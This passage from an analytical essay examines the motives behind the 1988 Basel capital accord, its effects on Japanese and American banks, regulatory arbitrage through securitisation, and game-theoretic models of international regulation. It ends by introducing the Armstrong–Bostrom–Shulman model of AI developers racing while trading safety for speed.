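If Japan's ministry wanted outside support against its banks, this was not unusual, because supervisors in other countries also used the Basel Committee this way. The historian Alexis Drach studied the Committee's minutes for *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* (2018). In December 1975, in the Committee's first year, Blunden told the members that it was "perfectly legitimate" for a supervisor to use the Committee's decisions to strengthen his position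 with his own country's banks. In 1981 a Belgian delegate reported that a Committee questionnaire on the risks of lending to particular countries had helped in discussions with Belgian banks.

It is less certain that the ministry wanted higher capital. Blom, relying on Chey (2006), writes that Japanese officials recognised in the early 1980s that straying too far from other countries' standards could cause friction. By this account, they designed a standard that looked similar but did not make banks raise more capital, which Chey calls "cosmetic compliance".

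That description fits the 1986 test that let banks count 70% of their unrealised gains on shares, but not the 4% target in the same guidance, which excluded those gains and which all thirteen city banks failed. A ministry that wanted only to look respectable abroad had no reason to publish a test that its largest banks could not pass.

But Tamura also finds that Japan's application of the accord fell short of its spirit throughout the 1990s, and blames this partly on the regulators' lack of will. The ministry may have wanted power over its banks more consistently than it wanted them to hold more capital.

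### Work on capital before the Japanese expansion

Supervisors had been working on common capital measures for more than a decade before the 1988 accord, which suggests that the accord was not only a response to Japanese competition. Goodhart, whose history of the Committee draws on its archives, found that the first papers its members received, in 1974, included several countries' capital requirements. The members compared these rules but did not try to decide which was best.

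According to *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, supervisors from the European Economic Community's member countries had begun even earlier, forming a working group in 1969 to discuss harmonising their banking laws. A 1977 directive told national authorities to establish solvency ratios for monitoring banks. By 1980 an advisory committee had worked out how to calculate them, with risk weights of 0, 20 and 100%.

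This European scheme already had much of the Basel accord's design. Claims on banks in a list of approved countries carried the 20% weight. Everything else, including loans to domestic companies, carried 100%, though national supervisors could choose a different weight for certain secured loans. Japan was on the approved list, so a European bank's claim on a Japanese bank carried the same weight as its claim on a German one. The advisory committee could not agree on subordinated debt, so it calculated capital both with and without it.

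Many of the same people worked on both projects. Drach counts at least seven European members of the Basel Committee who also sat on the working group at some time, and at least eight who sat on the advisory committee. Goodhart notes that some people belonged to all three bodies. The technical knowledge behind the accord therefore came largely from officials who had been comparing solvency ratios long before Japanese banks became a political issue in the United States.

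This is good evidence that concern about capital did not start with Japan, but safety was not the only European motive. As Blom points out, the Community wanted both sound banks and fair competition in a common market. After eleven years, interest in safety had led the Europeans to a common way of measuring capital ratios, but not yet to a minimum that banks had to meet.

Drach's archival thesis, *Liberté surveillée* (2016), gives the Europeans a larger part in the accord than Kapstein or Oatley and Nabors do. Drach concludes that the accord also grew out of a wish for convergence within Europe, and that most European countries wanted to strengthen their banks' capital. But Drach reports that France and Germany joined Japan in opposing the convergence exercise that began in Basel in 1984. A European government could favour more capital and still dislike a particular common rule, especially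 if its banks would struggle to meet it.

The Committee's calculations suggest that the rule was not tailored to Japan. From 1984 it tested various definitions of capital on large international banks, and it considered total ratios of 10% in 1985 and 9% in 1987. Both French and Japanese banks fell short. American and British banks could pass only if subordinated debt counted as capital. Goodhart thinks the final ratio of 8% "emerged naturally", because most banks already had ratios between 7% and 10%.

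It is also unclear how much direct influence banks had in Basel. Goodhart found few direct contacts between them and the Committee, since banks dealt mainly with their national authorities. Drach thinks this separates banks from the Committee too sharply. Of the fifty early members whose careers Drach could trace, thirteen worked in the private sector before or after serving on the Committee, including four of the seven Americans. These contacts gave members a good knowledge of banks' complaints, but don't show that members agreed with those complaints.

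### What officials said in Basel and in Washington

The Basel Committee put safety first in both 1987 and 1988. In its 1987 draft, it wrote that it had been trying "for several years" to strengthen banks' capital for the sake of stability. It also wrote that people had "increasingly realised" that convergence was desirable as a way to remove competitive inequality. The wording suggests that safety was the older aim and that fair competition had grown in importance.

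Four days before the Basle Committee released the final accord, its *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence* said in a note to editors that fair competition and safety were both at the heart of the Committee's work.

But the order of the aims is weak evidence. Banking supervisors are responsible for safety and would naturally mention it first. They also needed Japan's consent, so they could hardly present the agreement as a way to restrain Japanese banks.

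American officials spoke differently at home. In 1987 testimony to Congress, quoted by Kane, Corrigan of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed the greatest emphasis on capital standards, and specifically on "moving Japanese bank capital standards into closer alignment with emerging international standards". This is the most direct statement by a negotiator that equal competition was an aim.

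But Corrigan was speaking to legislators who had heard years of complaints from American banks. Two years later Feldberg, an executive vice president at the same New York bank, told a conference that the accord arose from two concerns about risk: banks' growing business in instruments that did not appear on their balance sheets, and capital rules that encouraged banks to take more risk by treating safe and risky assets alike. Feldberg mentioned competition only as the reason for acting jointly, because a country that acted alone could have put its banks at "a severe competitive disadvantage" and driven some business offshore.

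Both officials probably told the truth about part of the motive, and each chose the part that suited the audience. The regulators' actions are better evidence of the motive than their statements.

### The American proposal of 1986

The rule the American agencies proposed in January 1986 covered only American banks. It would have widened the gap with Japanese banks, so it makes no sense as an attempt to close that gap, but it does fit the regulators' stated worry about off-balance-sheet promises.

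The regulators turned to foreign governments only after the banks had objected. Competition was an obstacle to a safety measure, and the international agreement was a way to overcome it. Kapstein and Singer would both predict this sequence, and it matches the claim that equal terms were a condition for the measure.

One could object that the regulators never needed foreign help, because they had already imposed the 5.5% minimum on their own. Governments can indeed impose some capital requirements alone. Swiss law, for example, had included minimum capital ratios since 1934.

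The condition therefore applied to a stricter or broader rule, and it was political rather than legal. The 5.5% minimum was easier to impose because large American banks had already begun to improve their ratios by 1983, as Blom notes. The 1986 proposal also covered business that had previously needed no capital, and this time the banks' warning about foreign competition was enough to stop the regulators.

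These events are also hard to square with Oatley and Nabors's account, in which politicians are the main actors. Blom writes that Congress mostly lost interest in capital standards after passing the 1983 Act, and an official interviewed in 1992 recalled that Congress had little to do with the negotiations. Regulators decided to revive the issue in 1986, approached London and worked out the terms. Oatley and Nabors could reply that regulators knew what Congress wanted without being told, which fits Corrigan's testimony. But that reply brings their account much closer to Singer's, in which regulators act to keep legislators satisfied.

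### The concession on unrealised gains

The terms that Japan obtained also suggest that taking business from Japanese banks was not the Americans' main aim. The Americans had the leverage to refuse to count unrealised gains on shares as capital, but they agreed to count 45% of them. That was enough for Japanese banks to expect to meet the 8% requirement comfortably.

Blom adds that confidential interviews from the 1990s contradict the claim that the United States succeeded in pushing regulatory costs onto its competitors. This evidence concerns the result more than the motive, because a negotiator can want a harsh rule and settle for a mild one. The Americans also didn't concede everything, since they kept the gains out of core capital.

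The concession is easier to understand if the Americans mainly needed Japan to sign. A common rule that included Japan would have answered their own banks' objection, even if its terms were generous. Holding out for a stricter definition of capital would have delayed the rule at home and perhaps prevented it.

Kane doubts that any common ratio could have slowed the Japanese banks much. The rule applied to the capital recorded in a bank's accounts, but lenders care about what that capital is worth. Research by Kane, Haluk Unal and Asli Demirguc-Kunt found that the stock market value of the largest Japanese banks' capital peaked in 1987 and 1988 at more than 8.5 times the recorded value. Kane attributes the banks' cheap funding to this market value, to Japan's high savings and to regulations that limited competition for deposits, none of which would change under a higher requirement for recorded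 capital.

Kane thinks that American and European regulators saw the standard partly as a way to restrain Japanese banks, and misunderstood where those banks' advantage came from. This is possible, since people often act on mistaken economics. Kane also suggests a motive that has little to do with safety or fairness, which is that regulators wanted to protect their own importance, since it declines when their country's banks lose market share.

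The interests of American banks do not easily explain Britain's part in the accord. The Bank of England had developed its own risk-weighted measure in discussions with British banks after a domestic banking crisis in 1973 and 1974. When the Americans approached it in 1986, its reasons for agreeing included competition from Japanese banks in London, but also a wish to keep control of its own methods by resisting the European Community's capital standard. Without British support, the United States could have threatened to restrict foreign banks' access to New York but not to London.

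Taken together, governments' choices do not suggest a common plan to shift income away from Japan. American regulators first proposed a rule that would have hurt their own banks, then accepted generous terms for Japan to get a version of it adopted. American banks did want to weaken their Japanese rivals, and some officials in Washington shared that wish or found it useful to say they did.

### Why agreement came in 1987

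American banks were already complaining about Japanese competition in 1982, but this did not produce an agreement when Volcker first asked for one. In 1984 he suggested a minimum capital requirement of 5% of total assets, without risk weights, to the central bank governors in Basel, who rejected it. Competition alone therefore cannot explain why a similar effort succeeded three years later.

The Japanese share of international banking had grown, which made the complaint more urgent, but other things had changed too. The governors had rejected Volcker's figure but given the Committee a new mandate to work on convergence. According to Drach, they also strengthened its staff and let its chairman, Peter Cooke, make recommendations that not every member supported. By 1986 the members had a shared way of measuring capital, which they had lacked when Volcker spoke. The growth of off-balance-sheet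 business had also given American and British regulators another reason to rewrite their rules.

Competition mattered most for the speed of the negotiations. The banks' objections turned an American proposal into an international negotiation within a year. The pact between Washington and London then created a rule that might govern access to the two main financial centres, whether or not other governments helped to write it. Countries that had shown little interest in 1984 now had reason to join quickly, while they could still influence the terms.

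Without the Japanese expansion, Europe would probably still have adopted common capital rules at about the same time. The Community was preparing a single banking licence, adopted in 1989, which let a bank authorised in one member country operate in all of them, and governments would have been reluctant to admit banks with much lower capital ratios than their own banks had. Those rules would have been much less likely to cover Japan and the United States. In the end, the Community mostly copied the Basel accord into its own law instead of building on the ratios its advisory committee had developed.

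## Did the accord level the field, and did it make banks safer?

American bankers said they were losing business to Japanese banks largely because those banks held less capital. If they were right, American banks should have won some of that business back under a common capital ratio. But if Japanese banks were growing mainly for other reasons, the accord could equalise the ratios without helping American banks.

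### How much of the Japanese expansion came from thin capital

Japan's current account surplus, which covers trade and investment income, rose from $5 billion in 1981 to $86 billion in 1986, giving the country a great deal of money to lend abroad. The Bank of England's *Japanese banks in London* (1987) attributes the growth of Japanese banks to this surplus and to the gradual opening of Japan's financial markets. By mid-1987 they had 36% of the international assets of all banks in Britain, up from 27% at the end of 1983, but they made only 8% of the loans to British residents other than banks. Much of their London business was borrowing from other banks and passing the money to their own offices overseas, so their share of assets overstates how many customers they took from rivals.

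The same is true of some of their American business. Terrell, Dohner and Lowery (1989), in *The U.S. and U.K. Activities of Japanese Banks*, found that interest-rate limits and other regulations in Japan led Japanese banks to raise money through London, and that their American branches lent to companies based in Japan in place of the banks' head offices. American banks would probably not have made many of those loans.

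American banks also sold loans to their foreign competitors. Baer calculated in *Foreign competition in U.S. banking markets* (1990) that these sales accounted for more than two-fifths of the market share that foreign banks' American branches gained in business lending between 1980 and 1988. Reducing the capital they need is one of several reasons banks sell loans.

Baer, an official at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, tested the complaint that thin capital explained the Japanese banks' success. If it did, the large Japanese banks should have been the worst capitalised of the major international banks. Their accounts did show capital of only 2.5 to 3% of assets in early 1990. But the stock market valued even the lowest-ranked of them at about 16% of its assets, while no large American bank in the comparison reached 10% and three were below 3%. Baer concluded that the Japanese banks had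 grown quickly because they had plenty of capital, most of which did not appear in their accounts.

This conclusion relies on share prices at the top of a boom. Baer's valuations date from January 1990, just after the Tokyo market peaked, and the Nikkei index of Japanese shares had lost more than half its value by early 1992. A bank's share price can also include the value of government protection, which the bank cannot use as capital to absorb losses. But investors believed in these valuations while the boom lasted, so Japanese banks could raise money cheaply.

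The market for guarantees provides better evidence that a bank's credit standing mattered. Standby letters of credit are a kind of bank guarantee. Foreign banks' American branches issued 10% of those sold to American customers in 1980 and 53% in 1988. Japanese branches accounted for only a third of this increase, and Swiss, German, French and British banks also increased their shares. A guarantee's value depends on the strength of the bank that issues it, and bad loans had weakened the largest American banks.

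Japanese bankers themselves remembered several advantages. *Japanese Banking in the United States*, by Scher and Beechler, draws on interviews conducted in 1992 and 1993 with 62 people in or connected to Japanese banking. It describes a strong yen, cheap savings at home, high credit ratings, and core capital of 2.5 to 3.5% when American and British competitors averaged about 6%. One banker said that before the Basel requirements "we didn't pay attention to ratios or loan spread".

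That remark counts against the simplest version of the complaint, in which a Japanese bank worked out how much it saved by holding little capital and cut its prices to match. It also suggests that a binding capital requirement would have restrained a bank lending at tiny margins, because each new loan would have used up capital. Thin capital probably allowed the expansion to go as far as it did, but the main causes seem to have been the trade surplus, the strong yen and cheap funds.

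### What equal ratios did to costs

The accord left one of these advantages, cheap equity, untouched. The estimates of banks' cost of equity quoted earlier, 12.0% in the United States and 3.2% in Japan, come from Zimmer and McCauley's *Bank cost of capital and international competition* (1991). They can go into the break-even formula for the bank with 6% capital and the bank with 3%. Suppose that both banks can borrow at 3%. (The equity estimates are adjusted for inflation, so this rate is too.)

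| Capital | American bank's break-even loan rate | Japanese bank's break-even loan rate | Gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% in the US, 3% in Japan | 3.54% | 3.01% | 0.53 |
| 8% in both | 3.72% | 3.02% | 0.70 |

Requiring both banks to hold the same capital ratio widens the gap in their funding costs. Raising capital from 6% to 8% adds 0.18 percentage points to the American bank's costs, because it replaces debt at 3% with equity at 12%. The Japanese bank has to add more than twice as much capital, but its costs rise by only 0.01 points because its shareholders require barely higher returns than its lenders.

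American bankers were still right that capital rules cost them money. If their own regulators had let them operate with 3% capital, their break-even rate would have fallen by 0.27 points, about half the original gap. But they wrongly expected the same rule to cost a Japanese bank as much as it cost them.

The size of the result depends on the assumptions. Banks could meet half of the 8% requirement with tier 2 capital, some of which cost little more than ordinary debt. If the American bank kept its equity at 6%, the Japanese bank raised its equity to 4%, and both met the rest of the requirement with cheap tier 2 capital, the gap would stay at about 0.53 points. A fall in Japanese share prices could narrow it much more. If the fall led Japanese shareholders to require an 8% return, the gap would shrink to 0.32 points with 8% equity in both banks.

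The equity estimates are also open to question. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) reviewed more than 130 research papers for the Basel Committee in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*. They point out that such large differences could exist only if national capital markets were less connected than people often supposed, and that the overall cost of funding probably matters more to competition than the cost of equity alone. But Zimmer and McCauley found a similar difference outside banking, with a cost of equity of 4.5% for Japanese industry as a whole and 11.2% for American industry. This suggests that much of the banks' advantage came from national conditions such as saving habits and taxes, which a banking rule could not change.

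### What investors expected

Economists also used share prices to judge who would gain from the accord. An event study measures how a company's shares moved when important news came out, after allowing for movements in the market as a whole. The researcher first estimates how the shares normally move with the market, then calculates:

abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

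Here *a* is the shares' usual return when the market is flat, and *b* is how strongly they respond to the market. If *a* is zero, *b* is 1.2 and the market rises by 1% on the day of an announcement, the shares should rise by 1.2%. If they rise by 3.2% instead, the abnormal return is 2%. The researcher adds up these returns over all the announcements and tests whether the total is larger than chance would produce.

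In *A note on the stock market effects of the adoption of risk-based capital requirements*, Cooper, Kolari and Wagster (1991) measured how the share prices of 27 large banks in Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States responded to twelve announcements. These ran from the agreement between the United States and Britain in January 1987 to the signing of the accord in July 1988. Canadian, British and American bank shares fell, the American ones most, while the effect on Japanese banks was unclear.

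Wagster (1996), one of the three authors, repeated the work with more data in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* and reached a different result. The new study covered 57 banks in seven countries and eighteen announcements from the same period as before. It used a more elaborate statistical model and measured the market's reaction over a longer time. Shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63% in total, and the effects for the other countries' banks were not statistically significant.

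Wagster concluded that the accord had not removed the Japanese banks' pricing advantage. According to Jackson and colleagues, Wagster believed investors thought the other governments had in effect accepted the market share that Japanese banks had won, and that this acceptance had calmed a political dispute that was becoming dangerous for those banks.

If that reading is right, the gain is weak evidence about whether the accord levelled the field. An abnormal return reflects how the news differed from what investors had expected. In early 1987 they had reason to fear that Japanese banks might lose access to New York and London. An agreement that removed this threat could raise the banks' share prices even if it also took away part of their cost advantage.

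The method also assumes that investors learned the news on the day of the announcement, but Japan's Ministry of Finance had been leaking selected news of the talks to its banks. The period studied included the worldwide stock market crash of October 1987 and much of the Tokyo boom, which makes normal returns harder to estimate. An event study measures what investors expected, and those who bought Japanese bank shares in 1988 did not foresee that the shares would fall two years later.

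### Did capital ratios converge?

Capital ratios can show more directly whether banks became more alike. Jackson and colleagues give the average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets in each of the Group of Ten countries. The standard deviation in the table measures how far countries typically were from the group's average.

| Year | Average ratio | Standard deviation | Lowest country | Highest country |
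| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 9.3% | 1.6 | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| 1992 | 9.6% | 0.8 | 8.8% | 11.5% |
| 1996 | 11.2% | 1.6 | 9.2% | 13.8% |

The spread in countries' average capital ratios halved by the 1992 deadline but was back to its original level by 1996. This is roughly what one would expect from a minimum. The accord pushed up the lowest ratios but didn't stop other countries from raising theirs. By 1996 even the lowest country average was more than a percentage point above the required 8%, so the remaining differences had other causes, including national supervisors who demanded more than the minimum and banks that chose to hold more capital.

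For a bank that competes abroad, though, the whole gap between countries matters, including the part above the minimum. The gap between the highest and lowest countries was 5.1 points in 1988 and still 4.6 points in 1996.

Even two banks with the same capital ratio might not compete on equal terms. Scott and Iwahara's *In Search of a Level Playing Field* (1995) examined how Japan and the United States carried out the accord. It concluded that the accord had not significantly levelled the field between the two countries' banks, because the countries still differed in their safety nets for banks, accounting and tax rules, and approach to regulation.

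Lenders to Japanese banks could still count on a government rescue. Jackson and colleagues note that a common capital ratio can reduce this advantage, because government protection is worth less to a bank with more capital of its own, but the ratio does not remove the protection. Tax differences can also make the same ratio cost more in one country than in another. Accounting rules affect the ratio itself, since they determine when a bank must report a loss.

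Jackson and colleagues were more cautious than Scott and Iwahara, and found no persuasive evidence either way on whether the accord had significantly levelled the field. They thought many other things probably mattered more to competition than capital requirements. The accord raised the lowest capital ratios, but no study shows that it removed the cost advantage American bankers had complained about.

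### What the Tokyo crash did to Japanese capital

Japanese banks did lose their advantage in the early 1990s, partly because of the accord, though not in a way its drafters had planned. The accord let banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as tier 2 capital, which tied their capital ratios to the stock market.

The 55% deduction protected them less than it seemed to. The bank in the earlier example paid $10 million for shares now worth $30 million, so it counts $9 million of the gain as capital. If the share price halves, the gain falls to $5 million and the bank can count only $2.25 million, 75% less than before.

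This happened across the whole Japanese banking system after 1989. Unrealised gains made up 93% of Japanese banks' tier 2 capital in 1988, 70% in 1990 and 40% in 1992. Banks also found it harder to sell new shares after the crash. According to Scher and Beechler, companies had raised a record 8.5 trillion yen on the Tokyo exchange in 1988 and 1989, and a third of it went to banks preparing for the Basel requirements.

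Peek and Rosengren (1996) report in *The International Transmission of Financial Shocks* that many major Japanese banks, including seven of the world's ten largest banks, temporarily fell below the accord's 8% minimum. They studied how this affected lending in the United States, using half-yearly figures from 1988 to 1994 for 29 Japanese banks and their American operations.

Researchers usually struggle to tell whether a bank lends less because it lacks capital or because its customers want fewer loans. In this case, falling share prices in Tokyo reduced the banks' capital but had little to do with how much companies in the United States wanted to borrow. Peek and Rosengren found that the Japanese banks' American branches cut their lending when their parents' capital ratios fell. In Japan, where the banks had long relationships with their customers, lending kept growing slowly.

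Japanese banks made 18% of business loans to borrowers in the United States in 1990, but their share then declined. Other foreign banks mostly did not retreat, so a general slump in the American market is unlikely to explain the decline.

American banks did get some relief from Japanese competition, partly because of the capital requirement. Without it, Japanese banks could have put up with lower capital ratios for longer. But the accord alone had barely slowed them while share prices were rising, and it took a stock market crash as well to make them retreat. Scher and Beechler also blame the Japanese banks' own weaknesses. The banks had won American customers with cheap loans and offered little else, so the customers left when the banks could no longer afford to undercut their rivals.

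### Lax enforcement in Japan

Bad loans threatened the banks more than falling share prices did, but they appeared in the ratios much more slowly. Share prices are public, whereas a bank and its supervisor have some freedom to decide when to recognise that a borrower will not repay. Peek and Rosengren cite estimates that 6 to 7% of Japanese banks' loans were bad in the first half of the 1990s. The banks were slow to write these loans down, so their reported ratios overstated their health.

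Suppose a bank has $8 of capital for every $100 of loans, and $7 of those loans are bad. If it will recover half of the bad loans, it has already lost $3.50 and its true capital is $4.50. Until it admits the loss, it can still report a capital ratio of 8%.

Japan's government tolerated this kind of delay. Tamura describes a policy of forbearance towards bad loans, and politicians intervened in 1998 to change the regulatory and accounting rules. Tamura blames the regulators' lack of will, and also weak institutions that pressure from foreign markets did not overcome.

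Weak enforcement damaged both aims of the accord. A Japanese bank that hid its losses had less capital than it reported, and so less protection against failure. It also had an advantage over a foreign bank whose supervisor made it recognise losses promptly, though both were subject to the same 8% rule.

### Did higher ratios make banks safer?

Outside Japan, the early record was better. The average ratio in the Group of Ten countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, and countries that had started near or below 8% generally saw the largest increases. Banks usually met the requirement by adding capital rather than by lending less. Jackson and colleagues looked at twelve countries over eight years. Capital rose in 92% of the 96 cases, and both capital and risk-weighted assets rose in 73%.

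It is less certain that the accord caused the increase. Investors were also pressing banks to strengthen themselves after the losses of the 1980s, and every country in the comparison had adopted the same rule, so researchers had no countries without it to compare them with. They tried to get around this by comparing the behavior of banks close to the minimum with that of other banks in the same country.

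Jackson and colleagues describe a study of 94 British banks between 1989 and 1995, in which banks near their required minimum raised their capital ratios by 0.44 percentage points more per quarter than well-capitalised banks did. A similar study of Swiss banks found a statistically significant but very small effect. These results are consistent with the rule having worked, but lenders and shareholders also press weak banks to rebuild their capital, and the studies cannot fully separate the effect of the rule from that of market pressure. The accord may also have strengthened this pressure by giving investors a common figure for comparing banks.

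More capital makes a bank safer only if its risks do not also grow. Since all company loans had the same risk weight, a bank could replace sound borrowers with riskier ones, charge higher interest, and report the same capital ratio. Jackson and colleagues found that research on whether banks did this was limited and inconclusive, mainly because a bank's risk is hard to measure from outside.

### Raising the ratio without reducing the risk

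The evidence is clearer that banks engaged in regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging a business to meet the letter of a rule while keeping the risk the rule was meant to limit. Banks often did this through securitisation, selling loans to a separate company that paid for them by selling bonds to investors. A developer could try similar arbitrage with a legal threshold for AI models.

Jackson and colleagues give the example of a bank with $200 million of loans and $24 million of total capital, a capital ratio of 12%. The bank sells $42 million of the loans to a company set up for the purpose. That company raises $40 million from investors and borrows the other $2 million from the bank, agreeing to repay the investors first.

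The bank has kept nearly all the risk. If borrowers fail to repay $1 million of the loans, the bank bears the whole loss. The investors lose money only if losses exceed $2 million, or almost 5% of the loans sold. The bank in the example expects to lose about 1% of its loans, so the investors would lose nothing in an ordinary bad year.

But its capital ratio rises from 12% to 13.9%. American rules required the bank to cover its $2 million loan to the company entirely with capital, which leaves $22 million of capital for the $158 million of loans still on its books, or 13.9%. The bank could now make about $25 million of new corporate loans before its ratio fell back to 12%. It would then bear the risk of the new loans and most of the risk of the old ones.

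The bank does even better if the separate company makes the loans itself, so that the bank never owns them. The bank then needs capital of only 8% of its $2 million stake, and its ratio rises to 15%, the same as if it had sold $40 million of loans and kept none of their risk.

The accord also encouraged banks to sell their best loans this way. Investors demand less protection when the loans are sound, so the bank has to keep only a small stake and frees more capital. The riskier loans, for which 8% capital might be too little, stay on its books.

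By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had about $200 billion of securitised loans outstanding, not counting mortgages. On average this was more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Banks also securitise loans for reasons unrelated to capital rules, so only part of this was arbitrage. Even so, Jackson and colleagues concluded that for some banks such techniques were starting to make capital ratios less meaningful and harder to compare. If so, the rise in the average ratio overstates how much safer banks became.

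Rodríguez, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2002 that the accord had made the financial system less stable. One argument was that the accord favoured short-term loans to other banks, and that such loans contributed to the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998. This is a plausible criticism of one risk weight, but it does not show that banks would have been safer without a minimum capital requirement.

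Rodríguez preferred a simple ratio of capital to total assets, with no risk weights for banks to exploit. A bank could not improve this ratio by moving between assets with different weights, but it could still do so through the securitisation in the example. When the bank sells the loans, its total assets fall from $198 million to $158 million while its shareholders' equity stays at $22 million, so the simple ratio also rises, from 11.1% to 13.9%.

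## When does a wish for equal terms produce a strict common standard?

A wish for equal terms helped produce a minimum capital requirement in 1988, but it could have produced looser rules for American banks instead. Two small games help explain why it led to the requirement. Their payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

### Why both regulators end up lax

Two regulators each choose strict or lax capital rules for their own banks. Each regulator's payoff depends on how safe its banks are and how much business they win. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

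| | B is strict | B is lax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is lax | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Lax rules are better for A whatever B does. If B is strict, A gets 4 from lax rules and 3 from strict ones. If B is lax, A gets 2 from lax rules and 0 from strict ones. The same is true for B, so both choose lax rules and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest version of the regulator's dilemma that Kapstein described.

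A promise to be strict would not help, because each regulator would gain by breaking it. But suppose a lax regulator faces a penalty of 3. Being lax while the other is strict then yields 1 instead of 4, and being strict becomes the better choice whatever the other regulator does. Both regulators should welcome the penalty, since each ends up with 3 instead of 2.

No court could fine a member of the Basel Committee. Posner and Sykes (2012), in *International Law and the Limits of Macroeconomic Cooperation*, argue that agreements between states must therefore be self-enforcing, mainly through the threat that if one state cheats, the others will too. Suppose the regulators play the game every year, and both return to lax rules for good once either has cheated. A regulator that cheats gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). If a payoff of 1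 next year is worth *d* today, the later losses add up to *d* / (1 − *d*), so cheating brings no net gain as long as *d* is at least 0.5.

If the other regulator takes two years to notice, the cheating regulator collects the extra payoff twice, and *d* has to be at least 0.71. So an agreement is easier to sustain when cheating is detected quickly. Anyone could read a Japanese bank's reported capital ratio, but it took much longer to see how many bad loans supervisors were letting the bank hide.

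### How a threat of exclusion changes the rival's answer

Both sides want the common rule in the first game, but in the second, one country complains about a rival that is doing well under the existing rules.

| Outcome | Complaining country | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status quo | 1 | 4 |
| Common rule | 3 | 2 |
| Rival excluded from the market | 2 | 1 |

The complaining country proposes a common rule. If refusing would leave everything as it was, the rival refuses, because it gets 4 without the rule and 2 with it. Better enforcement would not persuade the rival, because it objects to the rule itself. A state joins an agreement only if it does better inside than outside, a condition Posner and Sykes call the participation constraint.

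Now suppose the complaining country can respond to a refusal by closing its market. If the rival refuses the common rule, the complaining country gets 1 from accepting the status quo and 2 from excluding the rival. It would choose exclusion, so the rival should believe the threat. The rival then gets 2 from accepting the common rule and 1 from refusing it, so it accepts, and the complaining country never has to close its market.

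Oatley and Nabors think the United States obtained Japan's agreement this way. The payoffs add up to 5 under both the status quo and the common rule, so the agreement only moves 2 units of payoff from the rival to the complaining country.

The threat works only because the complaining country is better off excluding its rival than keeping the status quo. If its own companies relied on loans from the rival's banks, its payoff from exclusion might be 0.5, and the rival could safely refuse. Matschke (2021), in *International Financial Regulation*, finds a similar limit in a model of international banking. A credible ban would make a country with lax rules comply, but the ban might not benefit the countries imposing it. It would shrink the market in which troubled banks sell assets, and the larger the excluded country, the greater the loss. By 1988, Japanese banks did so much of the world's international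 lending that shutting them out would have been expensive for New York and London too.

### Equal rules can be low or high

Neither game explains how strict the common rule should be. In the earlier example of two banks, the difference in their break-even loan rates was:

gap = (A's capital ratio − B's capital ratio) × (return on equity − cost of debt)

The gap is zero whether both banks have 8% capital or both have 3%. A banker who wants only to compete on equal terms has no reason to prefer 8%. If capital is expensive, the banker will prefer 3%.

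In the first game, the regulators prefer strict rules on both sides to lax rules on both sides only because they value safety. If they cared only about market share, they would find the two outcomes equally good and have no reason to negotiate. A strict standard therefore has to come from someone who wants safer banks and has the power to insist on it.

In 1983 Congress passed an Act that made it much harder for American banks to ask for rules as loose as Japan's, so their complaint about unfair competition became an argument for raising Japanese requirements. Without the Act, the same complaint could have been an argument for lowering American requirements. Congress did not, however, choose the accord's 8% minimum.

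A common standard can also weaken while remaining common. Basel II, the revised accord of 2004, let banks use their own models to calculate credit risk. Posner and Sykes report that only large banks could afford to do this, and that it allowed them to reduce their capital. Some scholars blame lobbying by those banks for the weaker standard, but regulators also underestimated the risk of mortgage-backed securities.

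### When only some of the rules are equal

A common capital ratio can also shift competition to rules that still differ. Viral Acharya's *Is the International Convergence of Capital Adequacy Regulation Desirable?* (2003) models this with countries that share a capital requirement but decide separately how readily to rescue a failing bank. Banks that expect a rescue have more reason to take risks, so a country with a generous rescue policy ought to require more capital, but a uniform requirement doesn't account for this difference.

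If one country rescues its banks more generously than others do, those banks can take more risk at their government's expense and cut into the profits of banks elsewhere. The central bank of a stricter country may respond by becoming more generous too, if it cares about the owners of that country's banks. In the end, every country may adopt the laxest rescue policy.

The break-even formula shows roughly how large the advantage is. Suppose two banks both have 8% capital, but lenders charge one of them 4.8% instead of 5% because they expect its government to rescue it. Its break-even loan rate falls by 0.92 × 0.2, or about 0.18 percentage points. That is nearly as much as it would save by holding two percentage points less capital.

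Governments could also try to agree not to rescue failing banks, but such a promise would be hard to believe. Posner and Sykes point out that closing a very large bank in a crisis can start a run on others, so a government that promised not to rescue it has good reason to break that promise. Banks know this, so they take more risk.

Countries also differ in how much they gain from a common rule. Matschke's model is about liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets that a bank keeps for sudden withdrawals. In a crisis, banks that are short of cash sell other assets cheaply, and the low prices hurt banks everywhere. If one country makes its banks keep more cash, prices fall less and all countries benefit, but its government counts only the benefit to its own banks. That benefit is very small if the country has a small banking sector, while its banks bear the full cost of holding less profitable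 assets.

Countries of similar size would all gain from adopting the level of regulation that is best for the world as a whole. Small countries among large ones would lose by joining, since they already benefit from the others' caution. Lowering the standard to persuade them to join could leave everyone worse off than with no agreement, because large countries would have to regulate less than they wanted and the less stable market would hurt the small ones too. This result assumes that all countries apply exactly the same rule, so it is less of a worry for a minimum like the one in the 1988 accord, which any country could exceed.

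Matschke also looked at 63 countries outside the Basel Committee. By 2015, 24% of them had adopted none of the ten components of Basel II, and countries with larger banking sectors were more likely to have adopted at least one. This fits the model, though small countries may also have found the rules too complex, or irrelevant to their banks.

### A race in which the winner can cause a disaster

In the banking games, regulators care about safety more than banks do. AI developers may have more reason to want safety, because a serious enough disaster would harm them too. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a model to see whether that risk would make competitors careful.

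Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to a maximum *μ*. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

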